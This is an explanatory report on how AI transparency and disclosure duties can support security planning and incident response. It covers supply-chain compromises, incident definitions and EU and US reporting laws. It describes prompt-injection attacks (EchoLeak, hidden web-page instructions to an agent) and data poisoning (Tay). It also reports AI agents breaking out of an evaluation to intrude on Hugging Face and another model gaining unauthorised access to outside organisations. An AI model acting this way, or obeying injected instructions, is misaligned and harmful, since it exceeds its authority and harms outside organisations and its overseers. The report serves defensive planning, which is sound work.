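# Using AI Transparency Obligations to Plan Security and Incident Response

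## How disclosure could help an organisation respond when an AI system fails

AI transparency obligations are legal or contractual duties to give specified information about an AI system to the public, a regulator, a buyer or the organisation that runs the system. An AI system here means a model (the trained program that turns inputs into outputs) together with the software, data, instructions, tools and safeguards through which people use it. Much of this information is also useful for security. In theory, an organisation that knows which components a system contains, how it performed in tests and when it last changed can plan for failures and deal with them faster. Some parts of this theory have better evidence behind them than others.

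Suppose a state benefits agency runs an assistant that answers claimants' questions and can look up their files. The agency bought it as an online service from a supplier, which built it around another company's large language model. A security firm then announces that attackers have slipped password-stealing code into a free software library that many AI products use to pass requests to models. The agency's head of security has to find out whether the assistant uses the library, which version it uses, and whether the supplier installed it during the hours when the bad release was online. She also needs to know which passwords and access keys the code could have read. Until she has answers, she can either leave a possibly compromised service connected to claimants' files or switch it off and send everyone to the phone lines.

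### Who holds which facts

The assistant reached the agency through a chain of organisations. A model developer trained the model, and a supplier (or vendor) combined it with other software and sold the result. The agency, as deployer, uses that product in its own work. The maintainers of the supplier's components typically have no contract with the agency and do not know that it uses their code.

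| Party | Facts it normally holds | Facts it normally lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How it trained and tested the model; when it changed the model | What each supplier built around the model |
| Component maintainer | Which releases are bad and what the bad code does | Who uses the component |
| Supplier | Which model and components are in the product; when it last rebuilt the product; which keys its servers hold | How much harm an outage or a leak would do to each customer |
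| Deployer | Which files and accounts the assistant can reach; its own logs; the cost of switching off | What is inside the product |

On 24 March 2026, an incident much like the invented case affected LiteLLM, an open-source library and server that passes requests from an application to many companies' models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), two malicious releases were available on the public index of Python software for about 40 minutes. They contained code that searched a machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM believed the attack had started with Trivy, a security scanner it ran in its own build process.

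Whether a user was affected depended on how LiteLLM had been installed. Someone who installed it that day without specifying a version might have received a compromised release. So might someone who had never chosen LiteLLM but used another package, such as a framework for building AI agents, that installed it automatically. Users of the official ready-made bundle were safe because it fixed its components at set versions. A deployer that bought a finished product could not have established any of this alone. The number of affected organisations is also uncertain. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) relays an August estimate of about 2,500 by the security firm CloudSEK, which described its figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification.

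The same questions come up when a failure isn't caused by an attack. LiteLLM reported that two of its ordinary releases in July 2026 broke prompt caching, the reuse of text that a model has already processed, for people running Anthropic's coding tool through one of Amazon's services. Teams that noticed saw their daily spending double or triple. Every request still returned a correct answer, so a deployer would have seen no errors, and the useful clue was the date of the version change.

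### The incident-response cycle

In 2012 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described security teams' established routine for handling incidents as a loop in which they prepare, detect and analyse an incident, contain the damage, remove the cause, recover, and then review what happened so they can prepare better. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), Revision 3 of NIST's guide, Special Publication 800-61, revised this model. The loop suited a time when incidents were rare and a separate team could resolve one in a day or two. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

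The new version has six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which is part of everyday risk management. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident. An organisation feeds back lessons from all six as soon as it learns them.

Most of what an organisation needs from its suppliers is part of preparing for incidents. Nelson and colleagues recommend current, automatically updated inventories of supplier services, and supplier contracts that cover the disclosure of vulnerabilities, threats and incidents. Where a provider takes on part of the response, the contract should set out who does what, how information flows, and whether the provider may act on the customer's behalf, for instance by shutting a service down. They rate most of these items as medium priority, meaning that the items directly support incident response but are not core to it. The guide covers only cybersecurity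 incidents, so the caching fault would probably fall outside it.

In the invented case, the agency detects the problem when it reads the announcement. It responds by revoking the assistant's key to the claimant files, and recovers once the supplier has moved to a clean version and issued new keys. If the agency had obtained a list of components a year earlier, it would have decided sooner after the announcement whether to revoke the key.

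### Log4j and the software bill of materials

Organisations have already faced this problem with ordinary software. Log4j is a free component that records what a program is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of other packages. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business privately reported a flaw that could give an attacker broad control of a machine. Another party disclosed it publicly before a corrected version was generally available, and defenders had to find their copies of Log4j before attackers did.

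Many organisations could not tell whether they were using Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a US government panel set up to study major cyber incidents, found that there was no "customer list" for Log4j and no list of the products that contained it. Vendors and their customers all had to search for it urgently. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks. During the emergency, the government's cybersecurity agency compiled a public catalogue of vulnerable products with help from researchers and vendors.

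A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. It is meant to exist before an emergency. A US Commerce Department agency published the baseline for SBOMs in July 2021, five months before the Log4j flaw became public (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026, *Driving AI Transparency*). The flaw made the need for this existing technical proposal obvious, though people often tell the story as if it had led to the SBOM's creation.

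The Log4j vulnerability was also the first big test of the software bill of materials (SBOM). The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found a vulnerable copy of Log4j with one. The board blamed inconsistent field descriptions, missing version numbers and a lack of automation among the organisations receiving SBOMs. The SBOM baseline was only months old, so this is weak evidence against a mature SBOM, but it is no evidence in favour of one either. Anyone proposing an AI component inventory, which extends the SBOM to models and datasets, has to explain why it would work better.

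### Disclosure, notice and access

Three different things can help the agency on its bad Tuesday, and discussions of transparency tend to run them together.

Disclosure is information that the supplier hands over before anything has gone wrong, such as a component list or a summary of test results. The organisation therefore already has it when a system fails, but it may be out of date by then.

Notice is what the supplier tells its customers during an incident. For example, in May 2026, after attackers published a malicious version of a package from the French AI company Mistral, LiteLLM told users that it was not affected because its code contacts Mistral's service directly and never loads that package. Customers could rely on that explanation and safely take no action. Notice is current, but the supplier chooses when to send it and is still working out what happened. After a second compromise,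 in October 2026, LiteLLM posted status updates through the day and later warned that some of the beliefs in them had been inaccurate or incomplete.

Access is the ability to inspect or test the system oneself. In March LiteLLM passed on scripts that search an organisation's build records for the bad versions. A supplier can run these scripts on its own records, but an agency that rents a finished service has no such records to search. Unless the agency has a right to inspect the supplier's records, it must rely on what the supplier tells it.

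The case for settling as much as possible in advance comes from a memo by Friedman and Leiserson, published in June 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They give strategic, economic and operational grounds for transparency about AI components. Strategically, it would establish that supply-chain risk management applies to models and data as well as to code. Economically, buyers who can see where components come from can avoid badly sourced ones, which gives suppliers a reason to choose better. Operationally, it would let organisations quickly assess and respond to newly found vulnerabilities. Only the operational benefit would help an organisation respond to a failure, though the economic effect, if it appeared, might make failures less frequent.

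Their plan has two tracks. Contracts and regulations would first require suppliers to keep an internal record of their components and answer questions about risks. Meanwhile, industry, government and researchers would agree on the minimum contents of a shareable inventory, which buyers could later require. Friedman and Leiserson want more than the internal record, because with that alone customers would have to query each vendor separately about every new threat. The Log4j incident supports their argument, since many organisations had to wait for their vendors. But the memo is advocacy, and Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so its concessions about the limits of inventories carry more weight than its claims.

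### The argument and what would refute it

Put together, the argument that disclosure helps an organisation respond to incidents rests on four premises:

1. Responders need certain facts quickly.
2. Suppliers hold those facts.
3. Disclosure can deliver the facts in an accurate and usable form.
4. The recipient has the staff, access and authority to act on them.

If any of the four conditions fails, a transparency obligation will do little to help an organisation respond to the incident, though it may still serve other purposes.

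An organisation would not need details quickly if it could respond just as well by switching everything off, changing every key and investigating later. That may be the right policy for one assistant with one key. The October compromise shows how little time there can be. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the bad release was downloaded about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was online. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was already trying stolen Amazon credentials. The facts that matter also vary between attacks. The malicious Mistral package ran only when a program loaded it, so "we never load it" was a complete answer. October's code ran whenever Python started on the machine, so a supplier would have had to say whether the package was installed anywhere.

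The Log4j case supports this premise less well than its reputation suggests. By July 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board knew of no significant Log4j-based attack on critical infrastructure, and attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted, though the Board noted that nobody kept authoritative figures. On that record, the best-documented effects of not knowing where Log4j was in use were extra work and delays, including delays in fixing other flaws.

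Suppliers don't always know what is in their products. When asked during an incident in December 2021, many had to go and look. AI suppliers may also never have received information about where their training data came from. Friedman and Leiserson want such gaps recorded as "known unknowns". An agency that has read "origin unknown" can then plan for the worst case. A separate problem is that many of the largest commercial developers have information about their training data and the ancestry of their models but withhold it as a trade secret.

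Disclosures would not help responders if they proved wrong, out of date or impossible to search during a real incident. The SBOMs of 2021 came close to failing in this way. Even an honest supplier's disclosure can go out of date. A component list drawn up in February would not show a bad version that an automatic rebuild pulled in on 24 March. An accurate entry also does not prove that a component is safe. In October, LiteLLM's own release pipeline built and signed a malicious version, so an inventory could have correctly listed it as a genuine release with a valid signature. AI systems also fetch outside data and call other tools as they run, and Friedman and Leiserson accept that an inventory cannot capture the state of such a system at a particular moment.

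Finally, organisations with the facts might respond no better than those without them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the most effective responders to Log4j knew where they used it, but they also had technical staff and practised procedures, so the finding does not show how much each advantage helped. Israel's national cyber agency attributed its quick repairs to having the right people and resources in place. Elsewhere, many organisations had not fully patched their systems seven months later, although the upgrades were free and the catalogue of affected products was public. Friedman and Leiserson concede that the new datasets do not, by themselves, significantly improve a customer's security. Even with a perfect component list, the agency could fail to contain an incident if nobody on shift had the authority to cut off the assistant.

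## What counts as an AI incident, and the kinds to plan for

Someone has to decide that an assistant's failure is an incident before anyone uses their authority to cut the assistant off. That decision starts the incident-response protocol, which sets out the agreed steps, roles and deadlines for detecting, containing, investigating, repairing and reporting an incident. Too narrow a definition leaves harmful failures in the ordinary support queue, while too broad a definition sends the response team to deal with every odd answer. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025), written by the software-security non-profit OWASP for security staff with no special knowledge of AI, found that no definition of an AI incident was yet widely accepted.

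### Four definitions

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed its definitions so that governments could compare what they record. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm, so an incident does not require an attacker. The harm can be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation.

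An event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm, but hasn't, is an AI hazard. Near misses are hazards. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or that could cause harm, so it is also a hazard. For example, the benefits agency's assistant has a vulnerability if it will obey instructions written inside any document a claimant uploads. If a claimant uploads such a document when the assistant happens to have lost access to the files, the agency has had a near miss. If the assistant sends a stranger's file to that claimant, the agency has an incident.

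OWASP's guide recommends the OECD definition as the most useful but then adopts a broader one, which covers any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". Because a raised risk is enough, many events that the OECD classes as hazards count as incidents under OWASP's definition.

The two legal definitions are much narrower, since they decide when a company must report to the authorities. The EU's AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

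- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Act's wording on rights also omits the word "serious", unlike the OECD's parallel definition of a serious AI incident. A fairly small failure could therefore qualify if it broke, say, anti-discrimination law.

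*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and loss of control of a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident of certain types. The last, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

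Companies sometimes report events that may not meet the legal threshold. In 2026 OpenAI filed a serious-incident report with the European Commission after its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own chatter. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, could not fit the event into the Act's definition: nobody had died, infrastructure kept running, and no published account pointed to a breach of rights or serious property damage. The Commission confirmed the filing but did not name the article it was made under. Hennis points to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI had signed and which says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This makes doubtful cases easier to report, so a report does not prove that the event met the threshold.

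Hennis also found that the Code mentions near misses three times, though the Act does not mention them. Developers are to consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model because of one. A deployer can do something similar by logging near misses and small failures under a broad definition like OWASP's, and having a lawyer check the more serious entries against whichever legal definitions apply.

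### Three hard cases

The definitions differ on failures with no obvious culprit. The table applies them, along with NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident, to three possible events at the benefits agency. Many security teams already use NIST's definition, which covers events that jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that violate security policies.

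| Definition | The assistant gives a claimant wrong advice | An update weakens the assistant's refusals, with no harm yet | An agent deletes files it had permission to edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: AI incident | Yes, if the claimant loses money or suffers other harm | No, a hazard | Yes, if the loss does harm |
| OWASP: AI incident | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: serious incident | Only if the harm is serious or the advice breaches rights law | No | Only if the harm is serious or the loss breaches rights law |
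| California: critical safety incident | No | No | No |
| NIST: cybersecurity incident | No | Only if the refusals protected data or systems | Yes |

Wrong advice is the easiest of the three to miss. It may cost a claimant a month's rent, but a security team that works from NIST's definition has no reason to open a case, because nobody broke in and the system stayed up.

Weakened refusals are harder to classify. Suppose the model developer ships an update, and the assistant now sometimes discusses one claimant's case with another, which it used to refuse to do. According to the law firm Hunton's summary, the European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents gives significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of a possible incident or malfunction. But the Act also requires one of the listed harms, so a malfunction that has caused none of them doesn't count as a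 serious incident. The agency would do better to treat the change as an incident as soon as someone notices it, while switching back to the old version could still prevent a leak.

The agent had permission to edit the files, but nobody meant it to delete them. Its log would record the deletion as a permitted action, which ordinary security alarms tend not to flag. The deletion still meets NIST's definition of an incident, because the information is no longer available. If the files held personal data, losing them might also breach EU data-protection law, which could make the deletion a serious incident under the AI Act even without a large financial loss.

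### Sorting incidents by kind

*Expect the unexpected*, Kumakaw's presentation from Google's trust and safety team, separates cybersecurity incidents, such as malware and unauthorised access, from AI incidents, which concern a model's output and logic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) instead sorts cases by whether someone attacked the AI, someone misused the AI or its data, or the AI malfunctioned on its own.

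These divisions are more useful in a review after the incident than in the first hour, when the responder often cannot tell whether there is an attacker. An assistant that reveals confidential data may be following instructions planted by an intruder, or it may simply have malfunctioned. OWASP's guide has separate lists of warning signs for AI compromise and ordinary cyber compromise, but some signs, such as a model file that no longer matches its recorded fingerprint, appear on both.

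For planning, it is more useful to sort incidents by the facts a responder will have to find. Most of the kinds below would meet at least one of the broader definitions. The loss of a supplier would usually meet none of them, but a responder would need much of the same information.

| Kind | Facts the responder needs | Who usually holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection with data leakage | What outside text the system reads; what data it can reach; whether a fix is in place; past inputs and outputs | Deployer for access; supplier for the fix and often the logs |
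| Poisoned training data, memory or retrieval sources | Which sources the system learned from or looks up; when they changed; the last clean copy | Model developer for training data; whoever runs the memory or document store for the rest |
| Compromised library or model file | Exact version; installation time; fingerprint of the genuine file | Supplier and component maintainer |
| Stolen credentials | Which keys leaked; what each one opens; who has used them since | Owner of the key and the service that accepts it |
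| Agent acting beyond its authority | Which model it runs on; its instructions and permissions; a full record of its actions | Whoever runs the agent |
| Harmful or false output | The exact exchange; the correct information; who else received the same answer | Deployer, if it keeps transcripts; otherwise supplier |
| Silent change in behaviour | What changed in the model, instructions or safeguards, and when; earlier results on the same tests | Model developer and supplier; deployer for its own tests |
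| Sudden loss of a supplier | Which products depend on it; how long service will last; which substitutes work | Suppliers for dependencies; deployer for its own uses |

### Malicious text and data

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a user's emails and documents, was vulnerable to it. They called the flaw EchoLeak. According to OWASP's guide, an attacker could send an email whose instructions seemed to be addressed to the human recipient, so Microsoft's filters did not catch them. When Copilot processed the email, it could send confidential material to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Microsoft fixed it, and no customer was compromised.

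EchoLeak was therefore a hazard in the OECD's terms, though OWASP presents it as an incident. Customers who read the announcement needed to know whether the fix already covered their service and whether anyone had already used the flaw. Microsoft could best answer both questions, but customers could better judge which mailboxes and folders Copilot could open, and so how bad a leak could have been.

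Deployers may also lack the evidence they need to investigate an incident. OWASP's guide advises investigators to study the wording of inputs as well as network traffic, because the attack is carried out through the wording. A deployer cannot search those inputs if only the supplier stores them. The attack text may also come from somewhere other than a message. Researchers showed that hidden instructions on a web page could make Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, pass a user's private information to an outside site. To investigate such an attack, the deployer would need a record of the pages the agent had read.

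Poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from or looks up. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it on Twitter. Users sent it large amounts of extremist material, and within hours it was posting hateful messages. Microsoft shut it down within 24 hours. Nobody had breached Microsoft's servers, so a search for an intruder would have found nothing. It would have been more useful to know which conversations had changed the bot and whether a clean earlier version existed. Microsoft both built and ran Tay, so it did not have to ask anyone else for this information.

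A modern deployer is rarely in that position. The agency's assistant might draw on three bodies of text: the data that trained the model, a memory of earlier conversations, and the agency's policy documents, which the assistant retrieves when it answers. The agency controls only the policy documents. If someone alters one of them, the assistant's answers will change although the model has not, and the agency can find the cause in their editing history. If the fault lies in the training data, the agency has to ask its supplier, which may have to ask the model developer.

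### Components and credentials

On 31 March 2026, a week after the malicious LiteLLM releases, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used developer tool (not the news outlet). According to NE Herald, OpenAI was among the companies that found a security issue as a result. OpenAI responded by strengthening the process that certifies its Mac apps as genuine, and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

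An organisation with OpenAI's app on its staff's computers depended on OpenAI to tell it whether those copies were genuine and whether to replace them. An AI component inventory would have helped only if it covered the tools OpenAI used to build the app, which even a complete list of what is inside the finished product can omit.

Model files carry a similar risk, because an attacker can hide a program in one. The usual check is to compute a checksum, a short code that changes if the file does, and compare it with the one the publisher lists. This works only if the published checksum is trustworthy. That came into question in July 2026, when an intruder got into Hugging Face, the platform from which many organisations download their models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets, and said that its published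 software packages had been checked and were clean. Users could not verify most of this themselves, but anyone who had recorded a model's checksum before the breach could have checked the file against it afterwards.

The same breach is a clear case of stolen credentials. A malicious dataset made one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines run the intruder's code, but it did not poison any model. The intruder collected credentials for cloud services and internal systems and used them to spread over a weekend. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution.

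Hugging Face's users needed to know whether their access tokens were among those exposed. The company had not finished assessing the effects on customers, so it recommended that they replace their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. This was sensible, because a token is usually easy to replace. But users could act quickly only if they knew where each token was in use, which Hugging Face could not tell them. Old keys also matter, since LiteLLM traced its October 2026 compromise to one that nobody had revoked.

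### Agents that exceed their authority

Hugging Face could see that its intruder was an autonomous AI agent. It used a log of more than 17,000 of the agent's actions to reconstruct the timeline and identify the credentials the agent had touched. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruder had been its own models, which had gone rogue during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). So the victim had the record of what the models did on its servers, while OpenAI knew which models they were and what task they were supposed to be performing. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more details, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date.

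This case shows a limit of customer contracts. Hugging Face had not bought or deployed the agent that attacked it, so it would have had no buyer's right to information about that agent. It depended on OpenAI's willingness to come forward and on whatever the authorities could demand.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a responder studying an attack from an attacker, so they blocked the work. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A response team should therefore find out before an incident whether its AI tools will handle real attack data.

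It is hard to say whether the breach met the legal definitions. California's law has criteria based on death, injury and a billion dollars of damage, none of which appears in the known facts. Its provision on deception might apply if the models deceived OpenAI to get out of their test, but not if OpenAI had designed the test to provoke such deception. In Europe, legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these events. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient. The questions to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc,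 2026) reports that formal investigations could open as early as December 2026.

A deployer's response should therefore not depend on how the law classifies an event. For example, an agent that enters systems it isn't authorized to access needs to be stopped whatever the classification.

### Failures without an attacker

Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a bereavement-fare policy that the airline did not have. The passenger relied on it and did not get the expected refund. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation. OWASP's guide classifies this as hallucination, in which a model produces false information that sounds plausible.

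To deal with such a complaint, an airline needs the transcript, the actual policy and a way to find other customers who received the same answer. The airline has the policy, but the transcripts may be on the chatbot supplier's servers. If the supplier deletes them after a month, nobody can work out how many people are owed money. The airline can correct the page itself if the chatbot retrieved an outdated one, but if the model invented the policy, the airline needs the supplier's help to restrict what the chatbot may answer.

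A silent change in behaviour leaves even less evidence. In one documented example, LiteLLM's faulty releases of July 2026 raised some users' bills while every answer stayed correct, and teams noticed because they watched their spending. There is no similar measure for a change in what a model refuses to do, and a deployer that never tested the old version has nothing to compare with the new one. This probably also keeps such cases out of the public record.

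The same symptom, such as wrong answers, can have two different causes. The developer or supplier may have changed something, such as the model, its instructions or a filter, or the world may have changed while the system stayed the same, which is called drift. If Parliament or a state legislature changes a benefit rule in April, an assistant that was accurate in March will start giving wrong answers even though nobody has altered it. A dated list of changes from the supplier would help the agency tell which cause is more likely. Without one, the agency may spend days looking for a software fault when it should be updating its documents.

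Organisations can also lose a working system for reasons unrelated to its performance. In early 2026 the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* traces the order to a dispute with the Department of Defense, which wanted to use Anthropic's model for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to exclude certain uses. The department designated the company a "supply chain risk" and gave agencies six months to stop using its technology.

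An agency that bought directly from Anthropic could check its own contract files. Finding Anthropic's models inside other suppliers' products was harder, because only those suppliers could say for certain where the models were. Even the suppliers might have struggled, since some products automatically choose among several companies' models for each answer, as the law firm Burr & Forman points out, and so may have no single model to declare. An agency with a list of the models each product could call, and a tested substitute for each important use, would have spent all six months switching to the substitutes.

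### Incident counts and their bias

The best-known historical figure on how common these kinds are comes from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. In 2021 it analysed 169 AI incidents since 1988. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of them involved no attacker, which leaves eight or nine that did.

The figure is good evidence that a protocol for attacks alone would miss many incidents, but weak evidence about the balance between attacks and other incidents today. In-Q-Tel drew its cases from the public media, which are more likely to hear about a discriminatory algorithm than about a theft that the victim keeps quiet. The analysis also predates ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and the spread of assistants and agents that read untrusted text and have access to other systems, so it includes none of the 2025 and 2026 attacks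 described above.

Newer public databases collect far more material, but they also depend on publicity. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses AI to summarise and label news articles. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) classified the July breach as an AI incident that arose from "malfunction or misuse". The entry is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI's announcement, when no one outside the company could have known which of the two it was. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms, many of which the OECD would class only as hazards. The two databases' totals are therefore not comparable, and neither total is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI systems are in use or how many failures go unreported. A rising total could mean more failures, more AI in use or more interest from journalists.

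Regulators do not have a reliable count either. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where they had affected the EU, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). California will publish anonymised, aggregated incident information every year from 2027, but its reporting threshold is so high that the publication may contain very little. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law.

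A deployer must therefore set its priorities largely from its own circumstances. OWASP's guide suggests scoring each risk by its impact, its likelihood and its "velocity", meaning how fast the damage follows the trigger. Public counts help little with likelihood, but the benefits agency can judge impact and velocity itself. It knows that a leak of claimants' files would do more harm than a doubled bill, and that an agent with permission to delete records could do its damage before anyone on the night shift reads the first alert.

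## What AI suppliers must disclose, and to whom

The benefits agency can work out for itself how much damage a leak would do, but it also needs facts from its suppliers to plan for one. The European Union and three US states now have laws that require AI companies to record many of those facts, though lawmakers mostly had other readers in mind. Regulators get the fullest documents, and the public and firms that build products on someone else's model get shorter ones. The deployer has to act when the system fails, but it often has no right to see more than the public can.

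The laws also bind different companies. The state laws apply only to developers of the largest models. The EU's AI Act covers developers of general-purpose models and providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is used for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring staff or deciding who qualifies for public benefits, or as a safety component of certain regulated products. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI.

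### What anyone can read

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models and puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. According to the think tank Brookings, the framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any changes within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

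Before releasing a new or substantially changed frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. The report gives the model's release date, languages, kinds of input and output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that this information can be included in a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits, safeguards and test results. The system card is therefore a good first place for a deployer to look.

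Few companies have these duties. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* names only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. If the agency's assistant runs on a smaller model, its developer may not have to disclose anything to the public under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows the Californian law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its framework and audit duties begin only on 1 January 2028. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, a developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must hire an independent third party to check its compliance annually. LegiScan's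 bill summary, *IL SB0315*, mentions rules on publishing the results. Such an audit could confirm that a developer follows its own framework, but it would not test the product that a supplier later builds on the model.

Suppliers may fail to publish what they are required to disclose. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. The allegation is not a finding by the state. A deployer can check in an afternoon whether the supplier of its own model has published the assessments it committed to, and ask about any that are missing.

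The EU requires model developers to publish less. They must publish a summary of their training content, which could help a deployer judge whether a poisoned public dataset is likely to affect its model. Article 50 of the AI Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to mark AI-generated content. The law firm Cobalt confirms that these rules have applied since 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marking. The Article 50 rules protect the people who use a system but give a security team almost no information about how it works.

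### What regulators receive

The AI Act's technical documentation comes closest to the file a responder would want. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must describe how it built the system, including any ready-made models or tools from other companies. It must record its test results, cybersecurity measures and the changes it makes over the system's life. The provider must keep the file up to date and give it to a national authority on request, but the Act gives deployers no right to see it.

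This duty has not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed sensitive use, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guides written before the amendment give the old dates. The amendment also simplified the documentation for smaller companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

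The duties on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models on the market before August 2025. Each developer must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request.

Companies must also report incidents, as each law defines them. Deadlines range from one to 15 days. Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* gives a 72-hour deadline for Illinois, but it appeared before the governor signed the bill, so the figure needs checking against the final text.

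| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, probably with the other high-risk rules: December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | August 2025 |
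| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | National cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | First warning in 24 hours; fuller notice in 72 hours; final report later | 11 September 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
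| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after deciding that an incident has occurred | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developer | The state | 72 hours, according to Gadget Review | January 2027 |

Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they comply, sets deadlines in days for reporting "without undue delay". Signatories send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. They then update the AI Office at least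 every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The five-day deadline matters most to a security team because it covers attacks on the developer and theft of the model.

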